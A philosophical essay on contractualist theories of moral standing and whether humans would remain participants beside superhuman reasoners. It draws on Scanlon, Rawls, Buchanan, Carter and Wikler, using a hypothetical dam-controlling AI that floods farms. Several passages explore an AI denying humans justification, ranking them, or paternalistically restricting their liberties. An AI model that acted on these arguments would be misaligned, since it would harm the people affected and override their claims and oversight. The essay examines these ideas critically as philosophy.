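# Whether humans would still count as participants in a moral community of superhuman reasoners

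## What contractualism requires of those who take part

Contractualism is a family of moral theories on which right conduct is conduct that one can justify to each person it affects. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out its best-known modern version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas, Stephen Darwall and Rainer Forst have defended related views. On all these views, morality, or the part of it they cover, is an exchange among beings who give one another reasons for their conduct, assess those reasons and answer for what they do. This report calls that practice mutual justification. A participant is a being who is able to join in it and is owed justification for that reason. Adult humans have so far been the only obvious participants, so philosophers could leave open whether the ability required is a fixed minimum or depends on who else is taking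 part. The answer made no practical difference, but it would if there were superhuman reasoners, meaning agents, artificial or enhanced, that far exceed every human in finding and weighing reasons.

Suppose a river authority has given an AI of this kind control of its dams. During a flood the system opens a gate, which saves a city downstream but submerges forty farms. The farmers lose their houses and land, and they ask it why. It could tell them that the total damage would otherwise have been greater. It could try to show them that it followed a rule they had no good reason to reject, given what other people stood to lose. Or it could reply that an agent of its ability owes explanations only to its equals, and that the farmers are no more its equals than their cattle are. Most contractualists would want to call the third reply an outrage. Whether their theory justifies that judgment depends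 on what it requires of those who take part.

Researchers have begun to design contractualist procedures for machines. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) describe a program for household robots and assistants that turns each affected person's objection into a formal argument for or against an action, then works out which arguments defeat which. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to approximate the agreements that the affected parties would reach. The systems would use real negotiation when the stakes are high enough to justify it, and otherwise simulate a negotiation or apply a rule from an earlier one. Both groups assume that humans have a side in the argument, though in the simulated versions the machine constructs that side as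 well as its own.

### Scanlon's test

On Scanlon's test, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. The test assumes that everyone concerned is looking for principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Finding one bad principle that permits the act does not show that the act is wrong, because a better principle might also permit it.

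Suppose a principle lets the river authority flood farmland whenever this lowers the total damage. To test it, one sets aside who the people involved are and considers the positions that the principle creates, such as owning land behind a gate or living downstream of one. Whoever occupies a position has reasons for or against living under the principle. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list the constraints that Scanlon puts on these reasons. An objection must concern what happens to the objector, rather than the value of the world at large. It must belong to a single person, so people cannot add their complaints together to make a stronger one. It must also be open to anyone in a similar position, whatever their personal tastes.

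The landowner can object to more than this year's flood. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives great weight to security, by which he means being able to count on certain things not happening to you. Under the principle as stated, nobody with land behind a gate could count on keeping a house. But people downstream could also object to a ban on all deliberate flooding, because it would leave them to drown. Perhaps a narrower principle would answer both objections by permitting flooding only to save lives and requiring warning and compensation. If so, and if the AI followed that principle, it did not wrong the farmers, even though they suffered a loss.

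Scanlon chose the word "reasonably" over "rationally", and the choice matters a good deal when one party is much stronger than the rest. Adams (2001) explains in *Scanlon's Contractualism* that a claim about what is reasonable presupposes a body of information and a range of relevant reasons, and concerns what those reasons support, not which refusal would best serve the refuser's ends. A superhuman reasoner therefore gains nothing in this test from being able to hold out longer than the farmers or make them regret asking.

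Adams also complains that judgments about what people may reasonably reject already involve so much morality that Scanlon's account of wrongness risks being circular. Scanlon replies that reasonableness itself only requires sufficient reason, given the relevant considerations. But he grants that two features of the test are plausibly moral conditions: it considers the personal reasons of all affected individuals, and it treats similar reasons of different individuals as equally important. Scanlon therefore assumes who participates and that their objections have equal weight, rather than deriving this from the test, so we cannot use the test to settle what standing humans would have alongside a superhuman reasoner.

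Whether an act is justifiable to someone is also a different question from whether it is good for her or good on the whole. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review essay on Scanlon, Darwall traces the difference to what each theory treats as basic. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, begin with the value of outcomes, while contractualists begin with the reasons people's interests give them to accept or reject principles. The two approaches can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose one stranger is stranded on a rock as the tide rises, five are stranded on another, and there is only one boat. A utilitarian sends it to the five because more good comes of it. Scanlon, who has revised his earlier treatment of such cases, asks whether the one could reasonably reject a principle that sends the boat to the five. Her reason to want rescue is as strong as that of any one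 of them, so it balances one of theirs. She has nothing to set against the reasons of the other four, so it would be unreasonable for her to reject the principle. A rescuer could in principle give her this explanation, since it takes her reason for objecting as seriously as anyone else's.

The verdicts also differ in other cases. An AI that secretly took over the farmers' affairs and ran them better than the farmers could would benefit them, but it might be unable to justify this to them, since people have reason to want to decide certain things for themselves.

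One relative of contractualism drops out at this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates it from contractarianism, a tradition that descends from Hobbes, in which morality consists of the forms of cooperation that pay for each self-interested party. The formal ideal of Levine and colleagues lies on that side of the line. They look for the arrangement *x* that maximises the product of the parties' gains,

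∏ Δuᵢ(*x*),

where Δuᵢ is the amount by which party *i* is better off than it would be without cooperation. (They note that Scanlon's standard could take the place of mutual benefit.) Now let the dam-running AI be one of the parties, and suppose that it has nothing to gain from the farmers. Its own Δu is zero, so the whole product is zero however much the farmers would gain, and there is no bargain to strike. On a view of this sort the strong have no duties to those who cannot benefit them, and it hardly matters how well the weak can reason. Contractualism rests instead on the equal moral status of persons, and on the encyclopedia's account this status comes from their capacity for rational autonomous agency. The capacity does the work that bargaining power does for Hobbes, so a good deal depends on how each theorist describes it.

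### How the five theories word the requirement

Scanlon requires participants to have what he calls judgment-sensitive attitudes. His 1998 book defines these, as Elmore (2021) reports in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, as attitudes for which it makes sense to offer or demand justifying reasons. Beliefs and intentions are the standard examples, and Scanlon adds hopes and fears. A headache would not qualify, because it makes no sense to ask what justifies it. Drawing on Alasdair MacIntyre, Elmore takes the requirement to be an ability to reflect on one's reasons. A dog that looks from its owner to the leash has a reason for what it does, but it cannot ask whether the reason is a good one. In the 2025 paper, Scanlon writes that the morality he describes applies "only to rational beings", because only they can have reason to accept or reject moral standards. Whether a being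 meets this condition depends on its own capacities, not on how well anyone else reasons.

Vandieken (2022) groups Darwall with Scanlon and R. Jay Wallace as philosophers who think morality is primarily about how persons relate to one another. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall observes that demanding something of someone, unlike pushing or threatening her, presupposes that she can recognise one's authority to make the demand and can act on it for that reason. He calls the ability to do this, and to make such demands in turn, second-personal competence. Those who have it have an equal authority to hold one another to account. This too is an ability that a being has or lacks, but it is an ability to deal with others, so a person can exercise it only when she can understand their demands.

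Rawls's account of who is owed justice has become the usual model, although his theory concerns the justice of a society's main institutions more than private conduct, and his parties choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance instead of vetoing them one at a time. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) names two moral powers: the capacity to have a conception of one's own good, and the capacity for a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on just principles. Rawls requires the sense of justice only to a certain minimum degree, and he is the most explicit of the five that this is a minimum. *Political Liberalism* (1993) adds that people need the two powers to the minimum degree that enables them to be fully cooperating members of society. That degree may depend on the society.

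Habermas requires participants to be competent in speech and argument. Under his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could approve of it as participants in a practical discourse, an argument about what to do. He takes the rules of such a discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. One rule admits every subject competent to speak and act, and others allow each of them to question or introduce any assertion and to express attitudes, wishes and needs. The admission rule does not require eloquence or cleverness. In practice, quick talkers often do better than slow ones. Habermas answers that the rules forbid coercion and exclusion, but this does not remove differences in skill.

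Forst, a student of Habermas, makes the claim to justification the basic right. In *The Right to Justification* (published in German in 2007), he describes human beings as creatures who give and ask for reasons, and argues that each of them has a right not to be subject to actions or norms that nobody can adequately justify to her. The justification must be reciprocal, which rules out claiming for oneself what one denies to others, and general, which rules out ignoring anyone affected. Forst attaches this right to a status and does not grade it, so any being who can give and ask for reasons has it in full.

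| Theorist | What a participant must be able to do | Minimum or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon | Hold attitudes for reasons, and assess those reasons | Minimum |
| Darwall | Make demands on others, recognise theirs and answer for one's conduct | Minimum, for an ability used in dealing with others |
| Rawls | Form a conception of the good and act from a sense of justice | Minimum, stated outright and tied to social cooperation |
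| Habermas | Speak, act and take part in argument | Minimum |
| Forst | Give and ask for reasons | Ungraded status, with no comparison |

None of the five states the requirement as a comparison, but superhuman reasoners could still make it harder for humans to meet. Darwall, Rawls and Habermas each describe the required ability in terms of a task, whether answering demands, cooperating or arguing, and a task can become harder when the other parties change. Someone who plays chess well enough to join the village club may be useless to a team of grandmasters, although the rules are the same. Scanlon's requirement is less open to this problem, since a farmer goes on having beliefs and intentions that answer to reasons however clever the AI may be. Yet Scanlon defends the limit to rational beings by appealing to a relation we can have only with them, that of living on mutually justifiable terms.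 This leaves open whether a being could satisfy the requirement and still be too different from the other party for the relation to hold.

### Three questions about standing

People who ask whether an AI "would have to justify itself to us" may have any of three questions in mind.

One question for contractualism is who can owe a justification. A dam wall that gives way wrongs nobody, because a wall does not act for reasons. An AI that opens a dam's gate and floods nearby farms owes the farmers a justification only if it is the right sort of agent, and great skill at solving problems may not make it one. A system might predict floods better than any engineer but have no way of treating a complaint as a reason to act differently. On Darwall's account, such a system would be a poor candidate for membership in the moral community. The people who built it and put it in charge would then owe the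 farmers a justification.

The people who are owed justification may not be the same group as those who owe it. A newborn child owes nobody anything, yet Scanlon holds that we owe duties to the child itself, and he lets a trustee object on its behalf to principles that would harm it. An artificial agent might be in the opposite position. On Scanlon's view, a reason for rejecting a principle is personal and comes from how one's life would go under it. An AI that could weigh reasons and answer for its acts, but for which nothing was good or bad, would therefore seem to owe justification to others while having no complaints of its own.

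A being may have moral standing, meaning that it is owed consideration for its own sake, without taking part in mutual justification. Scanlon quotes Bentham's remark that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, and agrees that what happens to a sentient creature can give us reasons that it is morally objectionable to ignore. Elmore reports that Scanlon distinguishes wrongness in this broad sense, which covers any serious moral objection, from wronging someone, which is possible only where justification is due. Torturing a cat is wrong in the broad sense because pain is bad, but on the view Scanlon prefers, it does not violate a duty owed to the cat. Elmore thinks this gets our relations with companion animals badly wrong, and points to the remorse people feel towards the animal itself. In the introduction to a later collection of essays, Scanlon adds that his account covers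 only part of morality and also leaves out several things commonly called moral faults, such as neglecting one's talents or failing to care about one's children.

If the farmers were not participants, the AI would not thereby be free to treat them however it liked. They can suffer, and their suffering would still count for something. But if their capacity to suffer were the only basis for their moral standing, they would have no claim to have their treatment justified to them. The AI might have good reason to spare them pain, as a farmer has good reason to spare his cattle pain, without needing to act on principles that they could not reasonably reject.

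### Three thresholds

Some invented numbers help to show where the disagreement lies. Let humans score 100 on whatever ability mutual justification calls for, let the entry level stand at 70, and let the AI score 10,000. (A single scale is a convenience. An agent might be brilliant at finding reasons and hopeless at answering for its conduct, and human abilities vary.)

Those who believe in a fixed threshold hold that it stays at 70, whoever else joins. Humans clear it by 30 points and the AI by 9,930, but both are participants in the same sense, because ability above the threshold makes no difference to standing. Rawls calls this kind of attribute, which everything within a range has equally, a range property. The AI therefore owes the farmers an answer, just as a human engineer would.

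Those who believe in a relative threshold hold that 70 was only what the requirement came to while everybody scored about 100. On this view, humans could lose their place without losing any ability. If participants must reach 70 per cent of the average score, a single AI scoring 10,000 among eight billion humans scoring 100 would not noticeably change the requirement. But once AIs make up more than about 0.43 per cent of participants, or one in 230, the average passes 143 and the entry level passes 100, which excludes humans. The average among the remaining participants is then 10,000, and the entry level rises to 7,000. If the standard is instead 70 per cent of the best participant's score, the first AI is enough to exclude all humans. If it is 70 per cent of the median, humans are safe as long as they are in the majority. The requirement might also depend on institutions instead of scores.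 If AIs rebuilt courts, contracts and public debate so that only an agent at 2,000 could find its way through them, a human at 100 could no longer take part.

A defender of a second threshold keeps the entry level at 70, with humans safely above it, and adds a higher line at, say, 1,000. She claims that anyone above this line has greater standing than persons have. The farmers remain participants and are still owed an answer, but the answer might be that a loss to the AI counts for more than a similar loss to them, or that it is permissible to sacrifice them for its sake where it would not be permissible to sacrifice one human for another. This conflicts with Scanlon's condition that similar reasons of different individuals are equally important, so anyone who accepts the higher rank has to give up or amend that condition. Unlike the relative threshold, the line at 1,000 does not depend on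 who exists. If there is such a line, humans have always been below it, but this has made no difference because nobody has been above it.

### The bearing on a superintelligence's goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at achieving goals. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He excludes goals too complex for any agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent whose goal is to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is a claim about which agents are possible and does not predict which ones people will build.

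Some philosophers, known as constitutivists, deny that an agent can have just any goals, because they think being an agent at all involves a commitment to certain norms or ends. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of every other. If a contractualist version of this argument succeeded, any agent capable of weighing reasons would have to justify its conduct to all participants. Whether this protected humans would depend on the threshold for participation. Under a fixed threshold, a superintelligence would have to justify itself to the farmers too, and could not consistently pursue a goal that required it to ignore their objections. Under a relative one, it might meet its commitment to every agent of its own rank and still flood the valley for any purpose that those agents had no ground to reject.

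## The case for a fixed threshold

In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), Rawls asks which features of human beings entitle them to equal justice. People differ in every natural ability, including the ability to see what fairness requires and act on it, so a theory that bases equality on such an ability seems to give grounds for ranking them. Rawls answers with the idea of a range property, such as being inside a circle. In a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin, the point (0.9, 0.4) is very close to the edge, but it is inside the circle just as much as the origin is.

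For persons, Rawls proposes the property of having the two moral powers to a minimum degree. Whoever has them to that degree is entitled to equal justice, and "nothing beyond the essential minimum is required". Because he sets only a lower limit, nobody can leave the range by having too much ability. His comparison with points inside a circle is misleading here, since a circle has an edge on every side. A superhuman reasoner with the two powers would be in the range along with everyone else.

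### The threshold as a step

On the scale introduced earlier, humans score 100, the AI scores 10,000 and the entry level is 70. Let S(*x*) be the standing of a being whose score is *x*:

S(*x*) = 1 if *x* ≥ 70
S(*x*) = 0 if *x* < 70

Before the AI exists, S(100) = 1. Once it exists, S(10,000) = 1 as well, and S(100) is still 1, because the formula contains only a being's own score and the constant 70. Someone defending this view would have to argue both that a being's standing depends only on its own score and that it stops rising once the score reaches 70. The calculation does little to support either claim. The two claims are separate, and other rules drop one or the other.

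| Rule | Human's standing before the AI | Human's standing after | AI's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standing in proportion to ability (score ÷ 100) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Second threshold at 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Relative threshold at 70 per cent of the best score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The human loses her standing only under the relative threshold. Under proportional standing or a second threshold, she keeps it, but the AI outranks her. Rawls and the philosophers who follow him argue mostly about whether some participants can outrank others. They say much less about why other beings' abilities should be irrelevant to whether someone has standing, since nobody had a reason to doubt this while all the known participants were human.

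Giving everyone a standing of 1 doesn't specify how much standing they have. *On The Problem of Defending Basic Equality* observes that everyone could have equal standing and very little of it. For contractualists, standing is worth having because it comes with a claim to justification.

### What Rawls does with greater ability

Rawls accepts that ability above the minimum has value. A greater capacity for a sense of justice, he writes, may show itself in greater skill at applying principles and marshalling arguments, which comes close to describing a superhuman reasoner. He classes this skill as a natural asset, like any other talent. People may gain from their talents only within his difference principle, which allows inequalities of income and position when they benefit the worst off. People of outstanding impartiality may have the benefits that properly go with the offices that need it,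 but their basic liberties remain the same as everyone else's. By this reasoning, a river authority could have excellent grounds for putting the AI in charge of its dams but no grounds for giving the AI greater basic rights than the farmers have.

Rawls thinks people suspect that an equality based on natural abilities must collapse because they have usually assumed a theory that tells us to maximise something. If the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction, rights may have to vary with how efficiently each party turns resources into satisfaction. Suppose the AI could get a thousand units of satisfaction from the electricity that gives a farming household ten. A utilitarian would have some reason to give the AI the electricity, and perhaps to write that priority into law. (Rawls grants that the usual utilitarian assumptions favour equality, but those assumptions concern humans.)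 A contract theorist has no total to maximise. She needs to know only whether each party can understand fair terms and keep to them, since, as Rawls puts it, "those who can give justice are owed justice."

Rawls also considers defending equality as a presumption that we should treat people alike unless someone gives a good reason not to. He points out that slave and caste systems can satisfy it, because it doesn't limit what counts as a reason. The presumption also doesn't specify which creatures it covers. An AI with a low opinion of humans could accept it and then quickly rebut it. Rawls objects to the suggestion that society should make the same proportionate contribution to the best life each person is capable of. That would give the more able a stronger claim on resources, and the best life open to a superhuman reasoner might require a lot of them.

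Rawls admits, however, that "none of this is literally argument". He presents the range property as the natural completion of his theory and does not derive it from premises. He also claims only that the two powers are sufficient for equal justice, and leaves open whether they are necessary. Humans therefore qualify if they have the powers, whatever else may qualify too.

A being meets his minimum by having the capacity, even if it has not developed it. He has infants and children in mind, but the point also applies to a future in which people leave most of their arguing to machines. They would be badly out of practice but would still have the capacity. Humans would fall outside the range only if they lost the capacity itself, however capable the reasoners around them were.

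### Buchanan's argument about enhanced people

The bioethicist Allen Buchanan provides more of the missing argument. Buchanan (2009), in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, asks whether genetic or cybernetic enhancement could produce post-persons, beings whose standing is higher than a person's. His reasoning carries over to artificial agents, because it does not depend on how a being came by its abilities. He uses "moral status" for a comparative matter, whether one being that counts morally counts for more than another. The philosopher Nicholas Agar disagrees with him, but the passages that Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, quotes make it possible to follow the argument step by step:

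1. All persons have the same moral status. Buchanan calls this the moral equality assumption.
2. On the Kantian account he favours, a being is a person if it has the capacity for practical reasoning and for mutual accountability, which means holding others to account and answering to them in turn.
3. What matters is whether a being has this capacity. Once it does, how well it reasons or answers makes no difference to its status.
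4. Increasing the capacity in someone who already has it would therefore produce an enhanced person and not a new kind of being with a higher status.
5. A higher status would need a threshold of its own, and nobody has given a convincing account of what lies at that threshold.

In the fifth step, Buchanan asks those who believe in a higher status to describe it before they expect anyone else to believe in it. He does not present this step as a proof, and he says we should not "confuse a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence".

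The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the best reason to accept that step is that accountability makes new kinds of relationship possible. We can dam a river or train a dog, but we cannot ask either of them to explain itself. If a being can answer for its conduct, we can make agreements with it, demand explanations from it, blame it and forgive it. We also acquire a duty to reason with it instead of manipulating it, as Buchanan stresses in a 2012 reply to the philosopher David DeGrazia. More of the same capacity may lead to cleverer agreements and better explanations, but it brings no further change of this kind. The farmers can still demand an explanation from an engineer who explains the flood badly, and they can still object even if they do it clumsily.

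Buchanan has another, weaker argument. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) reports that Buchanan contrasts his account with one he attributes to utilitarians, on which different interests lie along a single continuum. Such a continuum has no obvious place for a sharp line between humans and other animals. Most people draw that line, which Buchanan counts in favour of thresholds. But anyone who thinks the line is a human prejudice will draw the opposite conclusion, and a superhuman reasoner might well be among them. This argument therefore relies on our approving of where the line falls, while the argument from accountability does not.

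Buchanan infers from our experience of human equality that there is a strong threshold, above which no improvement in the relevant capacity, however large, affects moral status. Agar objects that the same experience also fits a weak threshold, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. He compares this with a language school, where two pupils may differ a good deal and both belong in the intermediate class, but a much better pupil goes into the advanced class.

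Agar is right that the observed equality of humans cannot settle the matter, because nobody has observed a being at 10,000. But Buchanan's case does not rest on that observation alone. A school has an advanced class because some material is too hard for intermediate pupils to follow yet. Similarly, to justify a second threshold in moral status, someone would have to name a change in how we ought to treat a being that is comparable to the change from training it to reasoning with it. Greater reasoning ability alone does not supply such a change. Buchanan therefore has a good argument that more of the same capacity would not confer higher status, but a much less secure argument that a capacity humans lack entirely would not.

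People also care about more than equal status. According to Gray, Buchanan himself fears that enhanced people might develop forms of cooperation that others could not join, much as bridge players may leave out people who can play only Go Fish, a children's card game. Those left out would have the same moral status as the enhanced people but might still have fewer rights.

### Declining to measure

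The political philosopher Ian Carter offers a different reason for ignoring ability above the minimum. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he proposes that respecting persons means treating them as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents. Once we recognise that someone is an agent, we do not assess how good an agent she is. Carter also calls this "evaluative abstinence". Bennett takes up the phrase in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect* and uses the idea to argue against forcing brain interventions on offenders.

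*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), a paper on whether AI systems could qualify as persons, gives a similar example, in which people must take a test of their sense of justice before they can vote or receive a fair share of resources. Almost everyone would pass, but having to take the test at all would be an insult.

Nobody can avoid assessing other people entirely. Teachers mark essays, employers choose between applicants, and most of us judge which friends to trust with money. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, answers the objection that he would forbid such everyday assessments by distinguishing two versions of the requirement not to assess people's capacities. The first applies only to the state in its dealings with citizens. Under the second, which he calls "twofold", individuals must also not assess one another's basic capacities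 as agents, and the state must not assess certain further capacities either. An AI in charge of a public river authority acts for the state, so the state's requirement would apply to it under either version. A private household robot would have more freedom to assess people.

A superhuman reasoner could decline to judge people by their abilities even though those abilities might be plain to it. It could perhaps see the limits of a farmer's reasoning in the first lines of her complaint. But a judge who has heard inadmissible evidence can refuse to base her verdict on it, even though she cannot forget it. Carter argues similarly in *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) that someone can have moral reasons to attend only to a range property without denying that the differences beneath it exist. On Carter's view, the AI must not let its knowledge of what the farmers can follow determine their standing,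 though it would need that knowledge to explain the flood to them.

It is harder to say whether the AI has a reason to abstain from ranking, because some of the human reasons do not apply to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention that people, including philosophers, have long denied that whole groups had the capacities required of a person. An AI could reply that it measures accurately, but the farmers would have no way to check this, and the AI would be judging a case to which it was a party. Humans also have a selfish reason to oppose ranking, since anyone who proposes it might rank near the bottom. The AI has less to fear, unless it expects a successor that scores much higher.

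That leaves the insult. Being sorted by someone who can see straight through you is humiliating even when the results are correct, and possibly more so. But if the farmers' humiliation mattered only as a kind of suffering, the AI could avoid causing it by measuring them in secret. To object to the secret measurement, we have to say that it wrongs them, which assumes that they are persons who deserve respect. Carter can explain to a being that already accepts this assumption why it should not keep reassessing them, but he cannot use the same explanation to persuade a being that rejects it. The case for a fixed threshold therefore needs some other foundation, and opacity can at most add to it.

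### Why the line should matter so much

Richard Arneson's 1999 essay *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* raises the main objection to all these accounts. If rational agency gives persons their worth, and they have it in different degrees, why doesn't having more of it give them more worth? A defender of equality can pick a point on the scale and say that everyone above it is equal, but she seems to have picked it to reach that conclusion. On the invented scale, the fixed threshold separates a being at 69 from one at 71 but treats a human and the AI as equals, although they are 9,900 points apart.

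Stan Husi raises a related objection, which Gray summarises. Some properties that matter to moral status, such as rationality, come in degrees. A being that loses enough of such a property drops out of its category, but one that gains the same amount stays in it. If the threshold is 70, a human at 100 who loses 40 points falls below it, while one who gains 40 keeps the same status. Husi holds that this asymmetry is too implausible to take seriously without compelling reasons.

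Gray cites Husi in support of Agar's weak thresholds, but Husi's objection applies to those too. With thresholds at 70 and 1,000, a human who loses 40 points still falls below the lower one, while a human who gains 40 still gains no standing. We could fully remove this asymmetry only by letting standing rise with every point, and then humans would differ in standing from one another. Husi accepts that humans are not moral equals, although Gray notes that Husi still thinks we must treat others with full respect. Anyone who uses Husi's argument to place the AI above humanity must also accept ranking the farmers against one another.

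Jeremy Waldron defends range properties in *One Another's Equals* (2017), and comparing them with territory makes the asymmetry look less strange. A town just inside a state's border is as fully in that state as a town at its centre. Moving the town ten miles outwards would put it under a different law, while moving it ten miles inwards would change nothing. We don't find this puzzling, because we know what borders are for. The comparison shows that such a property is not inherently absurd, but it does not show that moral standing is a property of this kind. To show that, we need to know what the line around persons is for.

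Rawls's remark about maximising theories does not meet the objection, because Arneson can ask his question without wanting to maximise anything. He need only assume that treatment should be in proportion to whatever justifies it, as we often suppose about praise or pay. Carter's account of status does somewhat better. In *Basic Equality Revisited* he argues that moral or political status is a social construction, and that we ought to make it depend on the range property and not directly on the varying abilities that underlie it. Citizenship works like this, since a country can grant it to everyone who meets a condition, regardless of how far they exceed it. But people can change a social convention, and if the security of humans rested on one, a society that included superhuman reasoners might adopt a narrower range. Carter's claim about how we ought to construct status is meant to rule this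 out, but that claim depends in turn on the demand for respect.

A better reply starts from what the capacity is for. We value some abilities because they let people do a certain thing, and people need only enough of them to do it. To be bound by a written contract, you may need eyesight good enough to read it, but excellent eyesight does not make your signature more binding. Mutual justification works similarly. A farmer has a claim to an answer because she can take in a reason, assess it and offer one in return. An AI that does these things brilliantly has no greater claim for that reason. If this is right, the threshold is the point where a being becomes able to take part, and this explains Husi's asymmetry. Losing 40 points would deprive the farmer of an ability she needs, while gaining 40 would only improve one she already has.

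Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on the same idea. They argue that a threshold is principled when it is set on the property that justifies the status, so that crossing it makes a difference to the basis for that status. They use this test to reject a minimum level of sentience as a condition for being a person. An AI just below the required level might understand justice and cooperate perfectly well, and the shortfall would have nothing to do with its ability to live with others on fair terms.

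Arneson might answer that taking part also comes in degrees, since someone may follow only half of an explanation. That is true, but the usual remedy is to explain better, and it would be odd to conclude that that person had only half a claim to an explanation. Some cases near the line will be unclear. DeGrazia, in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, doubts both that the most immature persons are significantly accountable for reasons and that accountability marks a meaningful break. Rawls expects his own minimum to be vague, and warns against confusing vagueness with the thesis that basic rights should vary with ability. A child does not become able to answer for what she does on any particular day, but it does not follow that a barrister has a stronger claim to justification than a bricklayer.

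Only the reply based on what the capacity is for therefore succeeds, at least for the kinds of ability humans already have. It explains why ability above the threshold stops mattering and roughly where the threshold falls. It does not show that the threshold could never move, because taking part might come to require different abilities.

### A minimum for artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use Rawls's minimum to decide which AI systems would count as persons. They take it from *Political Liberalism*, where Rawls wants an account of the person that citizens can share even if they disagree about souls or the nature of consciousness. His condition there is stronger than in the earlier book, because having the two moral powers is both necessary and sufficient for being "a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice". Howells-Whitaker and Lazar connect each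 power with mutual justification. A sense of justice enables a being to offer justifications to others, and a conception of the good makes it fit to receive them, because a being with no ends of its own would give others nothing to advance or impede.

Their main thesis is that neither power requires sentience, so an AI that felt nothing could still be a person. They think no current system qualifies. In their view, language models are already good at analysing moral questions but act on the answers far too inconsistently. They expect that only deliberate design would produce the two powers in a stable form.

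The stated condition requires only enough of each power for full cooperation in society, and greater powers do not make a being more of a person. A system broadly comparable to an ordinary human in the relevant respects would meet it. The condition is therefore modelled on ordinary humans and does not require them to keep up with the most able person around.

Some people might want moral standing to come in degrees, with persons graded by how sentient they are, humans at the top and machines somewhere below. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this a caste system, and they see no principled way to stop it from grading humans against one another. They add that humans would lose the top place if someone built an AI more sentient than they are.

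The paper does compare persons with one another when it discusses Rawls's circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. These include moderate scarcity and powers similar enough that no individual can dominate the rest. Artificial persons might copy themselves easily, survive indefinitely and live on electricity instead of food. They might need human cooperation no more than Aristotle's gods needed the city. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that the case for entering into fair terms might then fail, even among beings fully able to keep them, but they do not infer that anyone would cease to be a person. On their view, differences between kinds of person affect what each can claim but not the basis of the claims.

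Contractualists like Scanlon can agree, since they do not base the farmers' claim on what the AI can gain from them. The AI's independence may remove one of its motives for treating them justly without removing their claim. But if humans cannot resist the AI and have nothing it wants, their standing will protect them only as far as the AI acts on moral reasons.

Equal standing also would not settle how equals should live together. The rule of one person, one vote depends on being able to count persons, and it is unclear how many votes an AI should have if it can split into a million copies and merge them again. If every copy had a vote, AIs could outvote humans in every election even though humans kept their full standing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour new principles for such a society, rather than excluding artificial persons or extending the existing rules to them unchanged.

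Even under new principles, what counts as full cooperation would depend on the society's institutions, and superhuman reasoners might build institutions that humans could not use. Daniel Wikler raises a similar worry about civil liberties among the cognitively enhanced. If he is right, a requirement worded as a minimum could exclude humans much as a comparative one would.

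## The case for a relative threshold

Wikler, a bioethicist, approached the subject through the way societies treat adults with intellectual disabilities. His chapter *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) asks what would happen to civil liberties if some people became far more intelligent than the rest. In a passage that Hanson (2009) quotes in *Future Incompetence*, Wikler compares life on a farm with life in a city. People with mild or even moderate disabilities may get on well on certain farms and not think of themselves as slow. When they move to the city, which the majority has arranged to suit its own abilities, they become incompetent, even though their abilities have not changed. They now need supervision, and the authorities take away some of their rights to protect them.

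Wikler then puts today's normal adults in the same position. If an enhanced majority arranged society to suit itself, we might be unable to cope, and the majority might restrict our liberties for our own good. Wikler answers "In a word: yes" to the question of whether it would be within its rights. In *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the introduction to the volume containing his chapter, Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) call this a tentative yes. On their summary, the superior group might in some circumstances even have a duty to treat the rest of us paternalistically.

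### Competence and the demands of a society

Wikler's argument has four steps:

1. A society may restrict the liberties of people who cannot manage the tasks it sets them, if they would otherwise come to serious harm.
2. The majority's abilities fix how hard those tasks are, because the majority arranges society to suit itself.
3. A much more able majority could therefore make ordinary life too hard for people who are competent today.
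4. It could then restrict the liberties of those people on the same ground that we now accept for restricting the liberties of others.

Let *c* be a being's ability and *d* the ability that its society demands. The being is competent if

*c* ≥ *d*.

The invented scale from earlier, with an extra person at 60, shows how the result can change while everyone's ability stays the same.

| Setting | Demand *d* | Person at 60 | Human at 100 | AI at 10,000 |
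|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 40 | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| City built by humans | 70 | Not competent | Competent | Competent |
| City built by superhuman reasoners | 500 | Not competent | Not competent | Competent |

The human at 100 goes from 30 points above the threshold to 400 below it without getting worse at anything. The formula looks like the one for a fixed threshold, except that *d* depends on what other people or machines build, while 70 was a constant.

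Wikler distinguishes two views of what qualifies someone for full civic status. On a relativistic view, a person must not fall too far behind everyone else. On a threshold view, she needs enough ability to run her own life. In a review of *Human Enhancement*, Streiffer (2010) reports Wikler's conclusion that neither view gives our right to self-determination a secure foundation in a society of superhuman reasoners. The threshold view fails to do so partly because how much ability a person needs to run her own life depends on the society she has to live in.

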